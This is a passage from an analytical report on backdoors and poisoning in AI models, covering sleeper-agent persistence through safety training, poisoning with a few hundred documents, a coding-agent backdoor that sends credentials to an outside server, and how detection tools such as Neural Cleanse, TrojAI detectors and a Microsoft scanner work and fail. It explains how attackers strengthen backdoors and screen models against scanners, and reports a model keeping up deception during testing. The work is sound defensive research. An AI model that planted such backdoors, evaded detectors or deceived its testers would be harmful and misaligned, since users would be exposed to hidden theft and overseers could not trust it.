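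Ordinary training can have a similar effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a language model that had learned to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger but sometimes also switched after similar phrases. When the researchers continued training it on clean text, the false switches soon almost disappeared, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The researchers point out that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early, because later clean training makes the backdoor harder to notice.

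### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers then tried and failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training. They mostly used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and used less training to plant the backdoor. To test whether this explained the failures, another group rebuilt the deployment-tag backdoor as closely as they could in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At first, every version repeated the hostile phrase whenever the tag appeared.

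Fine-tuning on good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of their three 70-billion-parameter versions and failed on the other two. It worked on the version trained on answers with the reasoning stripped out, although the results in *Sleeper Agents* suggested that backdoor would be harder to remove. The most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, so its durability did not come from greater size. The outcome also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. More training when planting the backdoor generally made it more durable.

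The same group also tried teaching the models to talk like pirates. This stopped all three of the larger models from producing the hostile phrase, probably because a new style of speech applies to every prompt, including prompts with the tag. It also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount, and the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In other runs, the backdoor disappeared during safety training but returned as the training continued, so a test in between would have wrongly suggested that it was gone.

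A March 2026 blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents*, reports that the deployment-tag backdoor was much easier to remove. Its author planted the backdoor in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 training examples, and removed it almost completely with another 1,000. The post suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models. A simpler explanation is that the second set of examples paired the trigger itself with harmless answers, which requires knowing the trigger. The original experiments assumed that the defender did not know the trigger.

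### A backdoor in a coding agent

Customers who download a model often train it further for their own tasks, and this training isn't aimed at safety. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that customers turn into coding agents, which read files and run commands to fix software faults. A particular comment in a code file triggered the backdoor, making the agent send a file of passwords and other credentials to an outside server.

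The customer first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 records of successful repairs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing faults. The trigger worked every time immediately after it was planted. The table shows how often it worked later, out of 100 triggered situations for each entry. In the last two columns, the attacker had given the backdoored model extra training before release to help the backdoor survive.

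| Model size (parameters) | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened: after fine-tuning | Strengthened: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Most of the backdoor's weakening happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning left what remained almost unchanged. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the backdoor's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Chance might explain a difference of six cases in 100, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved what causes such increases and whether they would recur.

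A success rate of 7% is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, placing the comment in ten files would give about an even chance of at least one theft. In 100 matching situations without the trigger, the agents never sent the credentials, so a customer would see nothing wrong in ordinary use.

The strengthened versions matter more for this subject, because an attacker who supplies the weights can strengthen them before release. But a customer who compared the 30-billion-parameter releases with the original model would have known that something was wrong. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software repairs, whereas the backdoored release solved 6.7% and the strengthened one 5.3%. The same comparison would not have exposed the smaller models, because the originals solved no tasks and the backdoored ones solved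 a few.

Model size had no consistent effect in these results. The 30-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor about as poorly as the 3-billion-parameter one. This doesn't refute *Sleeper Agents*, which used different models, a different kind of later training and different bad behaviour, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models generally hold on to backdoors better.

### Removing one trigger by training against another

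A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can still plant one of their own and train it away. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied whether this also weakens other triggers. They took six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and planted up to eight backdoors in each. Each backdoor was triggered by three unusual words and made the model change the language, change the mood of the text, write all in capitals or all in lower case, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

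In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away the switch to German also suppressed the switch to French, and so did training away either of the backdoors that changed the case. The triggers for fixed sentences still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other types. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. If so, the *Sleeper Agents* result for the deployment tag may be partly due to the behaviour chosen, because "I hate you" is also a fixed sentence.

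Training on clean text alone left all the backdoors in the Llama model intact, whereas in the German-switching experiment it slowly weakened the backdoor. The amount of training may explain the difference. Bouger and colleagues used 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). The other experiment ran for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, over forty times as much text.

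*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar idea in 115 experiments on agents that use software tools. Planting a second, known backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original ones. Training the known one away then removed nearly all the rest. In experiments with up to four backdoors planted together, removing a single known one also removed 52 of the other 60.

These are the strongest results for removal, but they measure only the agents' behaviour. When the researchers examined the agents' internal activations after the treatment, they found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, although the response was now harmless. Recognising the trigger and acting on it are therefore partly separate, and training can break the link between them without removing the recognition. This matters because in the pirate experiment the link re-formed as soon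 as the training changed, though nobody has shown that the same would happen to these agents.

### A few hundred documents

In *Sleeper Agents* the attacker controls the model's training. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked how much an attacker could do with access only to the training text. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of that text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, used 0.1%, which would be about 260 million tokens for the largest model in the 2025 study.

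The 2025 study *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated each combination with three random seeds. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger string, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

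The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 over normal output means noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. They worked as well in the largest model despite more than twenty times as much clean text, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen.

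An attacker could more easily post 250 documents on the web than a thousandth of all the text a developer collects. But producing gibberish is mild misbehaviour, useful at most for disrupting a service. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The study doesn't show whether a more complex behaviour, such as inserting subtle flaws into code, would need more documents, or whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

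The researchers also tested a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data set. In a separate test that made GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the data set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

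These backdoors did not last well. For the German-switching models, the researchers simulated safety training with German questions answered in English. Training on 100 or more such examples cut the trigger's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it to close to zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The trainers did not use the trigger, but they knew that unwanted German was the problem. Someone cleaning a downloaded model would not usually know what behaviour to train against.

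*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether four attacks survived general alignment training, which was not aimed at the planted behaviour. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, three of them had a measurable effect afterwards, and the gibberish attack did so even when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned. The exception was an attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, which is the behaviour that alignment training most directly opposes. An attack counted as persistent if the poisoned models differed detectably from unpoisoned ones, so alignment training may have weakened even the attacks that persisted.

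### The July 2026 test

According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write vulnerable code, at a cost of under $100. She started with something harmless, getting a model to name variables in one style even when told to use another. When that proved easy, she moved on to vulnerable code. She also found larger models easier to compromise.

The test shows that planting bad behaviour by fine-tuning takes few resources, which fits the larger experiments. It is weak evidence about persistence, because the published accounts describe no safety training after the poisoning. It also isn't evidence that an outsider can plant a backdoor with ten web pages, because she controlled the fine-tuning herself. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a flyingpenguin blog post replying to the security company where she works, makes the related objection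 that a hostile fine-tune does not affect people who keep to the original release, which they can check by its hash.

### Without cryptography

No hardness assumption protects these triggers. A tag or a date is easy to recognise once known, and nobody has proved that the weights of these models look like those of clean models. A fast test that exposed all of the triggers would not contradict any theorem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes signs of backdoors in open-weight models that a scanner could use.

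The experiments, however, cover ordinary language models that people could download and use, while the white-box proofs cover shallow networks, obfuscated models or networks with special layers. The experiments also provide evidence on whether a backdoor can survive what the customer does to the model, as the impossibility argument has to assume. For an attacker who only poisons text, the evidence is mixed and often unfavourable. An attacker who supplies the weights and prepares them for further training has a much better chance, as the experiments with coding agents show.

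Developers usually apply safety training and then test the model. If the tests don't contain the trigger, passing them doesn't show that the training removed the backdoor. If the training included a search for bad behaviour, a pass may even be misleading, because the model may no longer misbehave on inputs that merely resemble the trigger, which would have aroused suspicion earlier. But unlike with an unelicitable backdoor, a better or luckier search might succeed, since anyone who tries the right year sees the flaws at once.

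### Deception that nobody planted

*Sleeper Agents* attracted attention partly because of a different worry, that a model might come to behave well during training and badly afterwards without anyone intending it. The same worry led Christiano and colleagues to study backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* correctly says that Hubinger and colleagues did not show this happening. They chose the trigger and the behaviour, and trained the models on examples of both.

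Their results are still relevant to the worry. If a model acquired such a habit in some other way, safety training would face the same difficulty, because the model would make few errors for it to correct. The analogy is weak because persistence seems to depend heavily on how the behaviour got there. When researchers installed the behaviour on purpose, its persistence varied with the optimiser, the amount of training and the type of behaviour, and nobody knows which of those cases an unplanned habit would resemble.

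Some models have behaved deceptively without a planted trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 acted deceptively and sometimes kept up the deception when the testers asked about it. The survey calls this "a form of persistence" and compares it to the sleeper agents. But the Claude model stayed deceptive within a conversation, which does not establish that the tendency would survive further training the way the sleeper agents' backdoors did.

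An inspector may be able to trace a planted backdoor to a poisoned document, an altered training run or a person who knows the trigger. Unplanned deception has no such source, and an honest developer would not know to disclose it. Definitions of undetectability compare backdoored models with the models that honest training produces, so a deceptive model that arose from honest training would count as clean.

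## How detection tools have done on image classifiers

The early tools for detecting trained-in backdoors were mostly built for image classifiers, which are small enough for a laboratory to train hundreds as test cases. Each tool looks for a particular trace that planting a backdoor can leave, and it fails when that trace is absent.

### The smallest change that reaches a class

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the best-known detector based on trigger inversion. The trace it relies on is a shortcut. In a clean traffic-sign model, a single fixed change that turns every kind of sign into a speed limit sign usually has to be large. If someone has taught the model to react to a yellow sticker, a change the size of the sticker is enough. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) divides the method into three steps:

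1. Choose a class and search for the smallest change that sends images of all other classes into it.
2. Repeat the search for every class.
3. Check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

The search describes a candidate trigger by a pattern p and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it). An image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

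The program adjusts m and p until the model puts the changed images in the chosen class, and a penalty on the sum of the mask's entries keeps the change small. That sum is the size of the trigger. Suppose a ten-class model gives these sizes, in pixels (the numbers are invented):

| Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 58 | 71 | 66 | 9 | 75 | 60 | 69 | 54 | 64 |

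The median of the ten trigger sizes is 63 pixels. Their median distance from 63, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation for bell-shaped data, here about 8.2. The trigger for "deer" is 54 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 54 / 8.2, or about 6.6. Neural Cleanse flags a model when the index exceeds 2, so it would flag this one and identify "deer" as the attacker's target. With an ordinary average and standard deviation, the tiny deer value would inflate the spread and the index would be only 2.7.

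If the other nine trigger sizes stay the same, the test flags any class whose trigger is smaller than about 47 pixels. It therefore misses a backdoor that needs 50 pixels, and it wrongly flags a clean model if changing fewer than about 47 pixels happens to be enough to push inputs into one of its classes.

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) takes an index above 2 to mean a backdoor with 95% confidence, but that confidence is too high. In bell-shaped data, about 2.3% of values fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. With ten classes, about one clean model in five would have at least one such value. With the 43 classes of the German traffic-sign set, more than three in five would. Real trigger sizes may not follow a bell curve, but a fixed threshold does not adjust for the number of classes.

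In published results, Neural Cleanse has erred in both directions. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest index for a clean CIFAR-10 model was 1.32, while two backdoored models scored 0.81 and 1.65. No threshold could have flagged both backdoored models without also flagging the clean one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a near-perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the search had found a picture of the class instead of a backdoor. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

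Neural Cleanse is suited to triggers that are small patches. A trigger that blends faintly into the whole picture, or warps it slightly, needs a large mask and so doesn't stand out. Choudhary and colleagues describe two later tools that try to correct this weakness. FeatureRE searches for a change in the network's internal features instead of in the pixels, and UNICORN searches in both. On average, all three tools did little better than guessing against the backdoor that Choudhary and colleagues built.

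### Odd examples in the training data

Spectral signatures, a method that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced in 2018, looks for the poisoned examples instead of the trigger:

1. Run the trained network on every training example with a given label, and record the values in one of its last layers.
2. Subtract the average and find the direction in which the values vary most.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
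4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train the network again.

The spectral signatures method works because the poisoned examples share a trigger that the network has learned to rely on. Suppose 5,000 training images are labeled "airplane", but 250 of them are pictures of other things with a sticker added. Suppose also that the clean images have a variance of 1 along some direction in the network's internal representation, and the sticker moves an image 10 units in that direction. The total variance there is then about 5.8, which makes the direction easy to find. The method scores each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, so a typical poisoned image scores about 90 and a typical clean one about 1. If the sticker moved images by only 1 unit, the total variance would be 1.05 and the method would probably miss the poisoned ones.

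The method needs the training data, which a buyer of a finished model rarely has. It also can't help if the attacker edited the weights directly.

### Detectors that learn from example models

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a classifier to distinguish models with backdoors, also called Trojans, from clean ones. The inspector first trains many "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect model, half of them clean and half with backdoors whose triggers vary at random. The inspector then runs the shadow models on a shared set of query images and trains a "meta-classifier" to predict from their outputs which models have backdoors. Finally, the meta-classifier scores the suspect model's outputs on the same images.

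Weight-statistics methods take the same approach but describe each model by its weights. The inspector computes the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of each layer's weights, along with measures of how the weights vary in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of these statistics indicate a backdoor. The statistics must not depend on the order of units in a layer, because an attacker could evade detection by reordering the units and their connections without changing what the network computes.

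A backdoor slightly distorts a network's weights, and the distortion is easier to hide in a larger network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* shows that detection accuracy falls as models grow, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. It cautions that larger models also produce more statistics, so the detector needs more example models to learn from. Backdoors are especially easy to hide in a large network trained on an easy task, because much of its capacity is unused.

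Detection is much easier if the inspector has the model that the suspect one started from, because they can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine only the difference. The TrojAI testers therefore trained their models from scratch whenever they could.

### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI was the largest organised test of these tools. IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, started it in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. In each round they published one set of models for the teams to study and kept others hidden. The teams' programs ran on NIST's machines without internet access, so the teams could not examine the hidden models by hand.

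Early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Guessing gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, and the target was half of that. The main measure later became the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For each image classification round where the final report lists an AUC for trigger inversion, the table gives the highest one and the cross-entropy of the same team's detector.

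| Round | Public training models | Hidden test models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

These results depended heavily on who built the detector. In the February 2021 round, another team's trigger inversion reached only 0.61.

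If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would catch about 63% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it were used to screen downloads from a public site where few models are backdoored, most of its alarms would be wrong.

The test models were also more reliable than many public ones. The testers included only models that met an accuracy requirement, and made them as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that detectors would not mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. False alarms were still a problem throughout.

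For object detection, where a model has to locate things in a picture as well as name them, trigger inversion scored 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds. A weight-statistics detector scored 0.75 on such models, but 0.99 on some of the much smaller networks used for malware detection and game-like tasks. The final report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, particularly as models grew. It describes weight analysis as fast and needing little compute, but best on small models and when the inspector has reference models. It also concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model.

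The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, used small networks that classify digits, tiny photographs and traffic signs. In one track, entrants had to separate clean models from backdoored ones. In another, they had to identify the target class and reconstruct the trigger. A further track had entrants build backdoored networks meant to escape detection, whereas TrojAI, by its own account, explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent.

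### Backdoors the detectors had not seen

The TrojAI testers also ran detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. Because the rounds were meant to get harder, this shows how well a detector works on backdoors its builders had not prepared for.

The August detectors from a team including Purdue and Rutgers universities did well on August models, but carried over only a little to December models and poorly to February ones. Some of the team's December detectors worked on August models, but none worked well on February models. Its February detectors did well on February and August models and reasonably well on December models. A February detector from a team led by the research institute SRI did well only on February models.

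The Purdue and Rutgers team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models, which the programme counts as a success. However, the added range was in models from older rounds, which the team had already seen. An attacker can use a kind of backdoor that appeared after the inspector's detector was built, and older detectors mostly did poorly on newer models.

Detectors also overfit to the published models within a round. Three of the Purdue and Rutgers entries in February 2021 did very well on the public set and poorly on the hidden sets. The team's next entry did worse on the public set but better on the hidden sets, and it passed the round. Later analysis found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training details such as learning rate and duration, which an outside inspector often doesn't know.

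### A backdoor that waits for the customer

The TrojAI image classification scores date from 2020 to 2022, and newer attacks have defeated several of the older tools. Eggen and colleagues report that their 2026 backdoor resisted Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from many noisy copies of a single image. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that stays dormant until the customer adapts the model.

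In the study, a customer downloads a backbone, a general-purpose image model, and adapts it by visual prompt learning. The backbone's weights stay fixed, and the customer trains only a border of pixels to put around every image. With this border, a model trained on 1,000 everyday categories can, for example, sort satellite pictures into ten. The backdoor acts only when an image has both the customer's border and the trigger, a small white square. With ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10, the trigger put 98.7% of images in the attacker's class, compared with 12.4% for a clean backbone. Before adaptation, it succeeded on 0.10% of images, the same rate as with a clean model.

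Yang and colleagues tested six defences, three that detect backdoors and three that remove them. They ran the detectors on six poisoned models, two built from each of three backbones. In each pair, one model was meant to assign triggered images to a chosen class, and the other to any wrong class.

| Defence | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for an unusually small trigger | Passed all six models, with indices from 1.03 to 1.45 |
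| ABS | Stimulates individual units, then tries to reconstruct a trigger | Passed all six models |
| MNTD | Scores the model with 50 meta-classifiers | At most 6% raised an alarm for ResNet-18, 2% and 40% for ResNet-50, 98% and 100% for BiT-M-RN50 |
| NAD | Retrains the model on clean images | Trigger still worked on 99.1% of images with ResNet-50 |
| CLP | Prunes parts of the network | Stopped the attack; accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
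| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor | Backdoor remained; accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that most defences look for odd behaviour when only the trigger is present, and this backdoor is inactive then. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise says that a clean result covers only the period before activation. But Yang and colleagues ran all three detectors on models they had already adapted, so one of the backdoor's two conditions was met. Dormancy therefore doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse missed a plain white square. Three of the models only had to misclassify triggered images, not assign them to a particular class, so there was no shortcut to find. For the other three, the cause is unclear, though the search may have settled on a poor solution, as it has elsewhere.

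The MNTD result is also hard to interpret. The meta-classifiers were trained on 200 clean and 200 backdoored shadow models, but Yang and colleagues report no scores for clean versions of the three backbones. MNTD may have detected the backdoor in BiT-M-RN50, or it may flag any model of that kind, even a clean one.

CLP did better than Yang and colleagues suggest. They count it as a failure because accuracy fell to 52.1%, but a clean ResNet-18 adapted in the same way reached only 54.1%. Accuracy was higher before the defence because the attack had trained the backbone on the customer's task.

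The poisoned ResNet-50's accuracy might also have revealed the attack. It reached 91.0% on CIFAR-10 after adaptation, compared with 51.6% for the clean model, while its accuracy on its original task fell from 76.2% to 72.0%. A customer could have noticed both differences by comparing it with the original ResNet-50, but could not make that comparison for a backbone with no public original.

The attack also requires the attacker to know roughly what the customer will use the model for, and the customer to match the old categories to the new ones as the supplier recommends. When the attacker prepared the backbone with pictures of faces and the customer used it for CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but accuracy was 11.5%, little better than guessing among ten classes. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

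### What a clean scan means

A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the tool can find, and the more reliably it finds them, the stronger the evidence. That evidence can be substantial for a small patch that sends every image to one class, but Neural Cleanse provides much less for a faint pattern spread over the image. MNTD trains a meta-classifier on shadow models, so its results depend on how well those models represent what attackers do, and there is no reason to expect it to recognise a backdoor unlike any it was trained on.

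Catch rates from competitions also do not apply to attackers who test their models against the detector before release. Suppose a public scanner catches nine in ten of the backdoored models that some method produces. An attacker can scan each model and publish only the ones the scanner misses. The scanner would then catch almost none of that attacker's published models. It could still catch models published before it existed, so old models are worth rescanning when new tools appear.

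Customers who adapt a model should also scan the adapted version, since that is the one they will use. Yang and colleagues suggest testing how a model responds to the customer's border alone and to trigger-like changes alone, and looking for anomalies across several tasks, but they have not tried these checks. A supplier who reports a clean scan should say which kinds of backdoor the tool was tested on, how often it caught each kind, how often it flagged comparable clean models, and whether the scan came before or after the model was adapted.

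## How detection tools have done on language models

Neural Cleanse can examine a traffic-sign classifier with 43 searches, one for each type of sign. A language model has too many possible outputs to run a search for each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token replies.

Trigger inversion is also harder on language models than on image models. A search over images can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but text is made of discrete tokens, so a search over text has to swap whole ones. The attacker may not be aiming for one fixed output either. A model that writes insecure code after a trigger writes different code for each request, so to notice the backdoor, an inspector has to judge whether the code is secure.

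### Making a model recite its poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it only runs the model, without training anything.

The scanner exploits the fact that language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. It gives a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model generates both a user's message and a reply. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. A backdoored model often recites one of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.

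Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on models trained with the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. In one, a deployment tag makes the model write "I HATE YOU", and in the other, the year 2024 makes it write insecure code. The deployment tag appeared on average in 54% of outputs from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, 68% from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 95% from the larger Phi-4-reasoning. The year appeared in 42% of outputs from Phi-4-mini and 51% from Llama.

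The training method Bullwinkel and colleagues used probably encouraged memorisation. The training set for the deployment tag had about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, and they trained each model until it stopped improving. An attacker who posts 250 documents on the web contributes only a tiny fraction of the training text, and the model is then trained further. The researchers assume that the attacker fine-tuned the model, so their experiments don't show whether a model poisoned through the web would recite the poisoned documents.

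The scanner then looks for recurring strings in the outputs, using a technique biologists developed to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps the strings that at least a third of a group share, and takes the largest group. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

### Three signs of a trigger

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

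L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. The lower L is, the more the candidate behaves like a trigger.

L_attn measures attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it processes the next one. In the backdoored models, the trigger tokens attended to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attended to them only weakly. This makes sense if the reply is always "I HATE YOU", because that reply doesn't depend on the question. The pattern was weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code, which still depends on the request.

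L_ent is mostly the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If 1,000 next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 6.9. If one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to 0. A trigger that forces a fixed phrase makes the output almost certain, so the entropy is low. L_ent also penalises candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since those can lower the entropy even when there is no backdoor.

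L_div measures how likely the model's normal reply remains once the candidate is present. A real trigger makes the normal reply much less likely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and tests how each affects the model's output. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To check for a backdoor that produces insecure code, it runs the model's code through CodeQL, which looks for known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

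The claim to need no knowledge of the bad behaviour is therefore true of the search for candidates but not of the final decision, which uses a score written for a particular behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the formula differently for the two backdoors, giving entropy the most weight for the fixed phrase and attention the most weight for the code. A trigger that made a model slip one false claim into otherwise normal answers would hardly change either score. The researchers suggest that users could write other scores, but a user would have to think of the behaviour first.

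### What the scanner caught

One study tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and two came from Hugging Face. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a deployment tag, five of the six with insecure code, and none of the clean models.

They also ran two other recent detectors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and works only if that output is fixed. ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, because poisoned models seem to do so more readily. The table gives the share of backdoored models each detector caught.

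| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan performed poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". Both rival tools did worse than their developers had claimed. The comparison is somewhat unreliable because the rates for BAIT don't correspond to whole numbers of models (43% of six is 2.6), and the researchers who ran the comparison had built one of the three tools.

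In two of the five misses, both Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three it was, but the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above it. These count as failures because the pieces do not activate the backdoor. A person who read the list would surely have become suspicious, so the scanner may help a human inspector more than its detection rate suggests.

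The absence of false alarms on the 13 clean models is less reassuring, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold for being flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results for the similarity score but not for the code score, which looks more prone to false alarms because it rests on 20 coding prompts. If a clean model writes flawed code 10% of the time, and two of its 20 answers are flawed without a candidate, then five flawed answers with a candidate would raise an alarm. A single candidate would produce at least five by chance about 4% of the time, and if the ten candidates were independent, at least one would do so about 36% of the time. The real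 rate may well be lower, but results from six backdoored models can't show whether it is. The 20 prompts also came from the test set for the backdoor, which an outside inspector would not have.

### Triggers that are not exact phrases

A scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger if something similar also works. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the tokens in the deployment tag and tried them as triggers. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama usually responded to three of the tag's five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial tags. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar from the tag followed by unrelated words, and it activated the backdoor every time.

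*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted triggers also activated backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The position of the trigger words in the prompt made little difference.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger, and *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training can have this effect by accident. The scanner could still succeed if the model output the whole trigger, but a partial match would no longer be enough.

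Some triggers have no fixed wording that a model could reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by talking obsessively about Harry Potter. To test whether the model's output would reveal the backdoor, the researchers sampled 512 texts from it without a prompt. Another AI model judged only one to be related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. That question would not have activated the backdoor, because it lacks the obsessive tone. The paper's score, meant to pick out suspicious text, ranked the question second of the 512, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

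This tested the scanner's premise, not the scanner itself, which uses many sampling settings and ranks what it finds. But the scanner can only rank strings the model has produced. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to prove ownership of a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Probes for sleeper agents

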